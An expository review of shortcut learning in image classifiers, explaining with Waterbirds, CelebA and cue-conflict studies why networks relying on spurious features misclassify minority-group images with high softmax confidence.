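# Why image classifiers that rely on shortcuts are confident when they misclassify minority-group images

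## Shortcuts, groups and softmax confidence

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes and assigns a probability to each class. It learns from labelled examples, but the labels don't indicate which part of the picture they refer to. If cows stand on grass in most of the training pictures, a network that detects grass instead of cows will score well until it is tested on cows in other places, such as a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its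 predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Classifiers often assign very high probabilities to these wrong predictions. This makes the mistakes more harmful, because a user who sets aside only low-probability predictions will miss them. To explain the high probabilities, we need an exact definition of confidence and a dataset in which we can count the images where the shortcut fails.

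The grass in the cow pictures is a shortcut feature, or shortcut, which many papers call a "spurious feature". The animal's shape is a core feature, because it is part of what the label means. The task determines which features are core and which are shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird photographs, where the scenery is a shortcut if the task is to sort birds by their bodies, but the relevant feature if the task is to sort them by habitat, in which case the body is the shortcut. The survey also distinguishes two kinds of correlation, either of which a classifier can exploit: those that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) and those that arise during data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

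### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most experiments on this subject use two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background and 5% have the other.

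The second dataset is CelebA, an existing collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond. Hair color is the core feature, and gender is the shortcut.

A group consists of all images with the same label and the same shortcut value, so each dataset has four groups. The training counts below are from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), and the test counts are from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

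| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
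| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

(Some papers attach the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, for example, list waterbirds on water as the group with 3,498 images.)

A minority group is rare in training, and the shortcut points to the wrong class for its images. The Waterbirds dataset has two such groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, 98.4% of training images with a land background show a landbird, while only 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. Land is therefore much stronger evidence of the class than water. The 56 waterbirds on land contradict this stronger evidence, so they are more exposed to shortcut errors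 than the landbirds on water.

CelebA is even more lopsided. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) notes that women make up over 94% of the blond training images, but only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so "woman" does not predict "blond". "Man" is a good predictor of "not blond", since 98% of the men are not blond. CelebA therefore has a single minority group, blond men, and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) counts the other three groups as majority groups.

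The test sets also differ. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could build a test set in which each class appears equally often on land and on water, and both minority groups are large enough to measure. (When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training set.) CelebA consists of real photographs, so its minority group can't be enlarged this way. Its test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and any claim about confidence on blond men rests on the same 180 photographs. Both datasets remain in use despite these limits. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a benchmark for removing unwanted concepts from the internal representations of recent vision models.

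Once images are divided into groups, we can measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way on each dataset until it classified nearly every training image correctly. On Waterbirds, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. These accuracies don't measure confidence. Worst-group accuracy would be the same whether the classifier gave all its wrong answers a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

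### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two classes and scores z₁ and z₀, the probability of class 1 is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀))).

In a two-class problem, the softmax probabilities depend only on the class 1 score minus the class 0 score. This difference equals log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)), the log-odds of class 1 against class 0. Below, "logit" means this difference.

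Write m for the log-odds of the true class. If m is positive the classifier is right, and if m is negative it is wrong. The true class receives the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Confidence is the probability of the class the classifier predicts, right or wrong, which is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|m|)).

Softmax confidence is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.73 at 1, 0.95 at 3, 0.993 at 5 and 0.999 at 7. Because it changes so little at high values of m, some researchers prefer to work with the log-odds directly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class, so that a probability of 0.5 scores zero, and reports many confident errors in the worst groups of its datasets.

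Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For two classes it is

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)),

close to zero when m is large and positive, and close to −m when m is large and negative. Standard training minimizes the average of this loss over all training images by gradient descent, that is, by many small changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Papers call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It uses images and labels but no group labels, and each group enters the average only in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the terms.

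A confidence of 0.99 means a 99% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated. *Neural Clamping* (2022) gives the standard condition for calibration, which is that among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Modern networks often fail this condition, but even calibration over a whole dataset would not protect the minority groups. In Waterbirds, 98.4% of land images show landbirds, so a classifier that uses only the background reaches its lowest average loss on those images by assigning "landbird" a probability of 0.984 every time. On fresh data with the same proportions, this classifier is perfectly calibrated but misclassifies every waterbird on land with a confidence of 0.984.

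So a confident error isn't necessarily a sign of bad calibration. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) recalibrates every classifier on held-out data before searching for confident errors, so that the errors it finds are not an artifact of poor calibration.

### The log-odds as a sum of evidence

Real classifiers see the bird as well as the background, so the two have to combine somehow. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label y, given an image with core features c and an attribute a such as the background, into three factors:

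P(y | image) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

The three factors describe the core features, the attribute and the class frequencies. If an attribute occurs far more often with one label than it does overall, the attribute factor is large and, as Yang and colleagues observe, raises the confidence in that label. Dividing the expression for one class by the expression for the other cancels P(c) and P(a | c), and taking logarithms then gives the log-odds as the sum of a core term, a shortcut term and a class-frequency term.

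For Waterbirds, we can calculate how large the shortcut term should be if we assume that, within each class, the background does not depend on the particular bird. A water background occurs with 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, a ratio of 19 to 1, so it adds log 19, or about 2.9, to the log-odds for "waterbird". A land background subtracts the same amount. The class frequencies subtract another 1.2, so a land background with the bird hidden gives log-odds of −4.1. This corresponds to a probability of 0.984 for "landbird", the same as the background-only classifier gives.

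On Waterbirds, at least, a trained network roughly follows the ideal reasoning that Bayes' theorem describes. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network three versions of each test image: the original, the bird alone on plain grey, and the background alone. The sum of the logits for the two partial images was close to the logit for the original. The researchers call this logit additivity and take it to mean that the network processes bird and background almost independently and adds the results in its last layer.

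### A running example

Suppose a classifier's log-odds for the true class are the sum of a core term from the bird, which is always 1, and a shortcut term from the background. The shortcut term is +6 when the background matches the bird and −6 when it does not. The log-odds are therefore 7 when they match and −5, which favors the wrong class, when they do not.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a model of this form, a logistic regression with one core feature and one shortcut feature. The core feature is a noisy copy of the label and the shortcut feature is a noisy copy of the shortcut, each coded as +1 or −1. The model also has inputs of pure noise, which it can use to memorize single examples. With the noise removed and weights of 1 and 6, it gives exactly the numbers used here.

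A waterbird on water gets a score of 1 + 6 = 7, so the classifier answers "waterbird" with probability 0.999, and the loss is 0.0009. A new image of a waterbird on land gets 1 − 6 = −5, so the classifier answers "landbird" with probability 0.993, and the loss is 5.007. The example uses a new image because the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified even the minority images in the training set correctly. Something besides these two terms must have enabled them to do so, but it did not work for many unseen images from the same groups.

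The sizes 1 and 6 are invented, and they probably understate the bird's influence in a typical network. In the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the logits for the bird alone tracked those for the full image more closely than the logits for the background alone did. The example better describes a network, or an image, for which the shortcut outweighs the bird.

Confidence measures the size of the summed evidence, not whether the features agree. In the image of the waterbird in the forest, the two features contradict each other, which reduces the size of the total from 7 to 5. After the softmax, however, confidence falls only from 0.999 to 0.993, a drop no user would notice. The output also doesn't show that the features conflicted, because an image on which bird and background agreed and each contributed −2.5 would also total −5 and receive the same 0.993. With the background covered,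 the same bird gets a log-odds of 1, so the classifier answers correctly with a modest probability of 0.73.

Dividing both terms by ten gives a total of 0.7 for the waterbird on water and −0.5 for the waterbird on land. Every prediction stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged in every group, but the classifier's confidence in its error on the waterbird on land falls from 0.993 to 0.62. Whether the classifier errs on the minority group depends on which term is larger, and its confidence in the error depends on the overall size of the terms.

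A confident error therefore raises two questions. The first is why the shortcut term comes to outweigh the core term, even though the bird determines the label in every training image and the background matches the label in only 95% of them. The second is why both terms become so large, even though a 95% match rate warrants a shortcut term of about 2.9, not 6.

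## What a confident minority-group error is, and how often it occurs

Whether an error counts as confident depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. In the running example, the classifier assigns the waterbird on land a probability of 0.993 of being a landbird, which is a confident error at a threshold of 0.99 but not at 0.999. Jones and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by considering all of them at once. They measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class, then give it a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. They call the result the margin, but "signed confidence" is a safer name because "margin" also has a geometric meaning.

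With two classes, signed confidence is m/2, half the log-odds of the true class. The waterbird on water scores 3.5 and the waterbird on land scores −2.5. For a threshold τ, a confident error is an image with a signed confidence of −τ or lower. An unsure error is an image between −τ and 0, where the classifier narrowly favors the wrong class. At −0.1, for instance, the wrong class receives a probability of 0.55. Accuracy counts this error and the one at −2.5 equally, but a user who sets aside every prediction with a probability below 0.9 will catch only the first.

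A confident minority-group error also differs from a confident error on an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a lorry given to a bird classifier. The classifier's training images include many forests and many waterbirds, and 56 of them show a waterbird in a forest. Only the combination is rare, so a filter that rejects images unlike the training data would have little basis for rejecting such an image.

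Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the labels. Jones and colleagues inspected 20 of the most confidently classified examples from two groups in a text dataset and found that 17 had the wrong label. Some of CelebA's labels are also known to be unreliable, so a classifier that confidently classifies a man labeled "blond" as "not blond" may sometimes be right.

### What happens when the classifier may abstain

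Jones and colleagues studied selective classification, in which a classifier answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ and otherwise abstains, perhaps leaving the case to a human expert. Coverage is the fraction of images it answers. Its accuracy on those images is

accuracy(τ) = (share scoring τ or more) / (share scoring τ or more + share scoring −τ or less).

Raising τ therefore tests for confident errors. If most of a group's errors are low-confidence, they drop out first and the group's accuracy rises, but if many are confident, its accuracy rises slowly or falls.

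The researchers ran this test on five datasets, using networks they had trained in the standard way, without group labels or any provision for abstaining. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, two text datasets and a set of chest X-rays called CheXpert-device. The X-ray task is to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a tube or other support device in the image can serve as a shortcut. The researchers selected the training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. The smallest group, patients with an effusion but no device, has 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. This group also matters most clinically, because these patients may be undiagnosed and untreated.

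| Dataset | Network | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | Background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | DenseNet121 | Support device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | BERT | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | BERT | Negation words | Rises slowly |

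Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that abstention worked well. Even on MultiNLI, where abstention helped the worst group, it helped the others more. When the classifier answered half of the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst.

The clearest case is CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group falls as the confidence threshold rises. This can happen only if the higher threshold rejects a larger share of the group's correct answers than of its wrong ones. Within this group, high confidence is therefore a sign that the classifier is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats bad ranking of answers by confidence as one of several causes of poor selective classification, and the CelebA result is an extreme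 instance of bad ranking. The paper recommends auditing confidence scores for spurious correlations.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) instead attributes the disparity to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. This would explain why a classifier abstains more often on those groups, but not why its accuracy falls on the images it still classifies, a fall that requires confident errors. In every dataset, the signed-confidence distribution that Jones and colleagues plotted for the worst group lies further to the left than the overall one, with disproportionately many confident errors. These plots show the direction of the effect more clearly than they show a rate, such as the share of blond men misclassified with a probability above 0.99.

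Jones and colleagues built a "group-agnostic reference" to test whether abstention affects groups evenly. At each threshold, the reference keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real classifier, but picks them at random, regardless of group. If the real classifier keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, then in a group with 60% accuracy the reference would keep 48% of the images as right answers and 16% as wrong ones. Accuracy on the kept images would rise to 75%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on their worst groups.

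The researchers found a similar pattern when they measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead of softmax. This method switches off a random part of the network on each pass and measures how much the output changes. They made ten passes, each dropping units with probability 0.1, and defined confidence as one divided by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability. The results were slightly worse, with a more marked drop in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. For the image networks, however, they added dropout only to the final layer, so all ten passes started from the same features. A network that had extracted the background strongly and the bird weakly would have done so in every pass.

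### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues prove a result that covers the CelebA pattern. Let F(x) be the fraction of a group's images with a signed confidence of x or less. The distribution is left-log-concave if log F is concave to the left of the mean. This means that, moving left in equal steps, each step removes at least as large a proportion of the remaining images as the step before. Normal and uniform distributions are left-log-concave, as is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread.

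Their proposition applies to distributions that are symmetric and left-log-concave. For these, the group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if its accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and falls steadily otherwise.

If a hypothetical group's signed confidence followed a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2, a classifier that never abstained would be 40.1% accurate on that group. This is close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured on CelebA's worst group.

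| Threshold τ | Same threshold as a probability | Right and answered | Wrong and answered | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 100% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22.7% | 40.1% | 62.8% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 0.982 | 10.6% | 22.7% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 4.0% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 27.5% |

Each entry in the "wrong" column equals the entry one row higher in the "right" column. The scores are symmetric about their mean of −0.5, so a score of τ or more is exactly as common as a score of −τ − 1 or less. Right answers are therefore one unit further out in the tail than wrong ones. Because the tail thins by a growing proportion, right answers become rare faster as the threshold rises, and the ratio of wrong to right answers climbs from 1.5 at a threshold of 0 to 2.6 at a threshold of 3. (For thresholds below 0.5 the proof needs one more step, because −τ is then above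 the mean.) Moving the mean to +0.5 swaps the two columns, and accuracy rises from 59.9% to 72.5%.

So a rule for abstaining can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on a group, provided the group's accuracy is below 50% before any abstention. Thresholding log-odds or probabilities has the same effect, since both rank the images in the same order.

CelebA's worst group, blond men, has only 180 test images, so its measured accuracy of 41.1% could be below 50% by chance. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies abstention in vision-language models, reports each group's error rate with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty of a proportion. The same kind of interval for the blond men's accuracy runs from about 34% to 48%, so the group does seem to be below 50%, where abstention hurts. The paper reports a group's error rate only when the classifier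 answers at least 25 of its images, which for the blond men is a coverage of 14%. With 25 images, an observed accuracy of 50% could be off by 18 points either way, so the low-coverage end of the CelebA curve is weak evidence.

The proposition doesn't cover Waterbirds, because the distribution there isn't symmetric. The worst group's accuracy is above 50%, which would imply that abstention helps if the distribution were symmetric, but its skewness is −0.30, so it has a longer tail on the left, where the confident errors are. The X-ray data are similar, with a skewness of −0.33. A second proposition extends the first to skewed distributions, but only when the skew reinforces the existing trend, as a right skew does when accuracy is already rising or a left skew does when it is already falling. On Waterbirds the left skew works against the rising trend, so neither proposition applies. The measured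 curve is consistent with these opposing effects. Accuracy rises at a moderate threshold, which removes unsure errors, and falls at a higher one, where a larger share of the remaining predictions comes from the left tail.

Abstention can treat groups evenly only if the classifier is unsure enough about its errors on the worst group. For the worst group to keep pace with the group-agnostic reference as the threshold first rises from zero, the ratio of its score density at the decision boundary to that of the other groups must be at least the ratio of their error rates. If a classifier misclassifies 40% of the worst group and 3% of the rest, the worst group must be at least about 13 times as dense there. On Waterbirds, the worst group's scores are instead more spread out than those of the other groups.

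Jones and colleagues take the distribution of signed confidence as given in all of these results, and leave open how the data, the network and the training procedure produce it.

### Training with group labels

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss over all training images, so it needs a group label for every training image. When Jones and colleagues repeated their own experiments on networks trained this way, the groups had much more similar accuracies before any abstention. Worst-group accuracy then increased consistently with the threshold, about as fast as the group-agnostic reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

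The distributions of signed confidence also changed. Under standard training, the worst group's distribution lay well to the left of the overall one, but under group DRO the two looked similar. Equal accuracies don't guarantee this, because the model can make the same number of errors on two groups but be much more confident in its errors on one of them. The loss function probably explains the change. An image with log-odds of −5 has a loss of 5.007, about seven times that of an image exactly on the decision boundary, so the easiest way to reduce a group's average loss is often to correct its most confident errors or make them less confident. In standard training, those errors would add little to the average loss if the group supplied only 1.2% of the images.

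However, the group DRO networks also used much stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than the standard networks, at 1 versus 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.1 versus 0.0001 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, their learning rate was also 100 times lower. Strong weight decay can itself keep logits small, so the comparison shows that this combination of objective and settings brings the distributions together, but not how much of the change comes from the objective.

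### Evidence that confidence is still useful

Two other research teams have used confidence, or a similar measure, to improve results on minority groups. This seems at first to conflict with classifiers making confident errors on those groups.

*Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces CosMoS, a method for choosing among classifiers with different weaknesses. On Waterbirds, the standard network correctly classified about 76% of each minority group, and a network trained to rely less on the shortcut correctly classified about 87%. The standard network was about four percentage points more accurate on the majority groups. CosMoS tries to use the better network for each kind of image without knowing the groups. It rescales the logits so that the networks are comparably calibrated, sorts the test images into clusters of about 50, and assigns each cluster to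 the network with the highest average confidence on it.

Regret is the average gap across groups between a method's accuracy and that of the best single network for each group. The standard network had a regret of 16.0 points on CelebA and 5.9 on Waterbirds. CosMoS reduced these to 1.5 and 0.7, while choosing a network separately for each image reduced them only to 7.0 and 2.8.

This is compatible with confident errors, because CosMoS compares confidence between networks. Suppose it compares the network from the running example, which has terms of 1 for the bird and 6 for the background, with one that has terms of 6 and 0.5. On a waterbird on water their log-odds are 7 and 6.5, so the shortcut network is more confident. On a waterbird on land they are −5 and 5.5, so the other network, which is right, is more confident. But the shortcut network still gives its wrong answer a probability of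 0.993, while the other network gives the right answer 0.996. These differences in probability are tiny, which may be why averaging over a cluster helps. Chen and colleagues did not measure how confident the errors were.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, come closer to contradicting the effect. They report high uncertainty around minority groups. Their clearest demonstration uses Colored MNIST, in which a network distinguishes handwritten ones from eights and the color of the digit is the shortcut. A standard network was right on only 3.74% of one minority group. Their method has a network output an amount of evidence for each class, and they define uncertainty as

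u = K / (K + total evidence),

where K is the number of classes. With no evidence u is 1, and with abundant evidence it approaches 0. When they plotted the test images by their internal representations, the uncertain ones clustered around the minority groups. They add that uncertainty correlates with group membership on all their datasets, but they give no figures for this.

However, their uncertainty measure isn't the softmax confidence of a standard classifier, and their training loss includes a term that penalizes evidence, which directly discourages overconfidence. On the larger datasets, Ye and colleagues also retrained the last layer on half of the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, and 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, so the background gives the new last layer almost no information about the class. The result is therefore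 good evidence that a network's internal features can be used to identify which images are at risk, but weak evidence that the original classifier was unsure about them.

### A map of confidence on synthetic images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use a synthetic dataset, Squares, that lets them plot a network's confidence over every combination of class feature and shortcut. Nobody can do this for birds and backgrounds in photographs. Each Squares image shows a small red square on a plain background, with some noise added. The class depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Because only these two brightness values matter, the researchers could generate images over a grid of both and color each point by the network's prediction, with stronger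 color for higher confidence.

They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, from scratch on 800 images. In the symmetric version of the data, the background matches the class in 98% of images, which leaves eight training images in each minority group. The network classified every training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%. On the map, the boundary between the classes is almost a straight line at a fixed background brightness. The square hardly affects the classification, so a minority image with a very dark or very bright background is as far from the boundary as a majority image with the same background, but on the wrong side.

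Delzer and Bender then retrained the last layer on 32 of the training images, eight from each group, following the method of Kirichenko and colleagues but without fresh data. The map barely changed because the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so their loss was close to zero and left almost nothing to correct.

In the asymmetric version, class A appears equally often on both backgrounds, while 98% of class B appears on one of them. Class A outnumbers class B by 25 to 1 on the background that is rare for class B. On the other background, class B outnumbers class A by only about 2 to 1, so the network has to use the square to do well. Worst-group accuracy was 12.0%, with nearly all of the minority group misclassified, but the loss of confidence that Delzer and Bender describe is among class A images on the background typical of class B, a majority group with a quarter of the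 training data. The maps show confidence only as shades of color, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of confident errors, but they suggest that a network becomes unsure where the shortcut is ambiguous, and not necessarily where it is wrong.

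## Experiments that set the shortcut against the object

Blond men in CelebA differ from blond women in gender, but perhaps also in hair length, age, lighting and the reliability of their labels. Any of these could be the reason a classifier does worse on them, and a comparison of two naturally occurring groups can't separate them. Editing can. If a researcher replaces the background of a picture and leaves the bird alone, any change in the output comes from the new background or from the editing itself. (Waterbirds, with its pasted birds, is already a collection of edited images.)

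An edited pair of images can also show how much the shortcut contributes to the log-odds. In the running example, moving the waterbird from water to land changes its log-odds from 7 to −5. The bird contributes 1 in both images, so the difference of 12 is twice the background's contribution, which can be calculated as 6 from the two outputs alone. Most experiments of this kind record only the predicted class, which shows whether the log-odds crossed zero but not by how much.

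### The shape of one class with the texture of another

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture, a repeating surface pattern such as fur. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than a background, since wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant. But a network that relies on skin alone will fail on a drawing of an elephant.

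The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. All four networks they tested classified all of these pictures correctly. A network that couldn't recognize a texture by itself would hardly be misled by it. They then used a style-transfer program, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the pictures into 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category.

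Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
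| ResNet50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet50 on a copy of ImageNet in which each image was redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of the model's answers that matched the object's shape rose from 22% to 81%, which shows that the preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

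These percentages count predicted labels and don't measure confidence. The paper does give probabilities for one cue-conflict image, a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet50 assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. That left about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including every breed of cat. The top probability was only 63.9% because the rest was spread over other wrong answers, and almost none of it went to cats. One example can't show how typical this is.

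### Was it really texture?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that many cue-conflict images are hard for anyone to recognize. In their study, people identified the shape in 78% of the images and the texture in only 42%. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet50) did far worse when they could choose among all their classes, as they do in normal use. Their top answer matched the shape on 4% of images, the texture on 21%, and neither on the other three-quarters.

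Scoring only a preselected list of classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and "rabbit" isn't on the list, the answer counts as "cat". The restricted list therefore overstates how well networks use either cue, but not necessarily how much they prefer texture. On these averages, texture accounts for 84% of the answers that match either cue when all classes are allowed, and 60% with the restricted list.

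Another objection, made in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), is that style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. The paper also notes that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) made the background white and then gradually restored its texture. ResNet50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount restored. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did. The shape score therefore depends on how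 much of each cue a picture contains, as well as on the weight the network gives it.

There are replies to both objections. On image quality, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and found only 6 of the 1,200 cue-conflict images on which all 19 models failed. This is a lenient test, because an image passes if even one model succeeds. *3DB* (2021) offers a better reply. It renders three-dimensional models of objects in near-photographic quality, needs no style transfer, and puts the foreign texture only on the object. With eight objects and seven animal skins, changing the texture cut ResNet-18's accuracy by 90–95% on images it had previously classified correctly, and the new predictions usually fitted the texture better than the shape.

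Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measure what fraction of the original accuracy remains.

| Cue weakened | Method | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing filter that preserves edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3×3 grid of patches | 97% | 83% | 94% |
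| Local shape | Shuffling a 6×6 grid of patches | 76% | 28% | 62% |

The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and have no inherent bias towards texture. The evidence on texture is weaker than the table suggests. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about half of the texture at nearly the same settings, and shuffling small patches adds artificial edges. The 50 test photographs per category were mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, so they may contain more than enough evidence even after one cue is weakened. Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture, since the "bottle texture" in the original experiment was a picture of many bottles side by side, which contains a good deal of local shape.

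Kim and colleagues also find less reliance on texture. They built a test with 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten recognizable mainly by shape and ten by texture. They showed the networks each cue separately and scored how high the correct class ranked among all classes. On this test, ResNet50's preference for texture was 0.49, or almost even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

These results are compatible with the original ones if the two kinds of test measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Disagreement is the relevant case for errors on minority groups, such as a waterbird in a forest. The re-examinations do weaken the claim that the cue networks follow is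 purely texture. They don't show how confident the networks were in the wrong class, because Kim and colleagues scored ranks and Burgert and colleagues scored accuracy.

### Swapping the background

Backgrounds make a cleaner test than texture because they aren't part of the object. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program and recombined objects and backgrounds in several ways. They released the resulting test sets as ImageNet-9, along with a public competition called the Backgrounds Challenge. The results below are for a ResNet50 trained on unedited photographs of the nine classes, where random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

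| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a different background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.2% |
| Background only, with the object covered by strips of background | 43.6% |

The second row controls for the unnatural look of edited images. Pasting an object onto another background from its own class keeps the background's class evidence but introduces the same rough edges as any other paste. This lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Using a background from a random class instead lowered it by another 14.3 points, and rough edges can't explain this further loss because both sets have them. Xiao and colleagues call this further loss the background gap. It was 13 to 22 points for the networks they trained on the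 nine classes and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

The network also did better on black backgrounds than on random ones. A mismatched background apparently adds evidence for a wrong class, like the −6 in the running example, as well as failing to support the right one. Black backgrounds are unnatural too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the background gap.

The researchers then searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background in the collection made the network answer with the background's class. Most backgrounds did this for only a few objects, so 87.5% is not the error rate for a typical background. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insects as insects.

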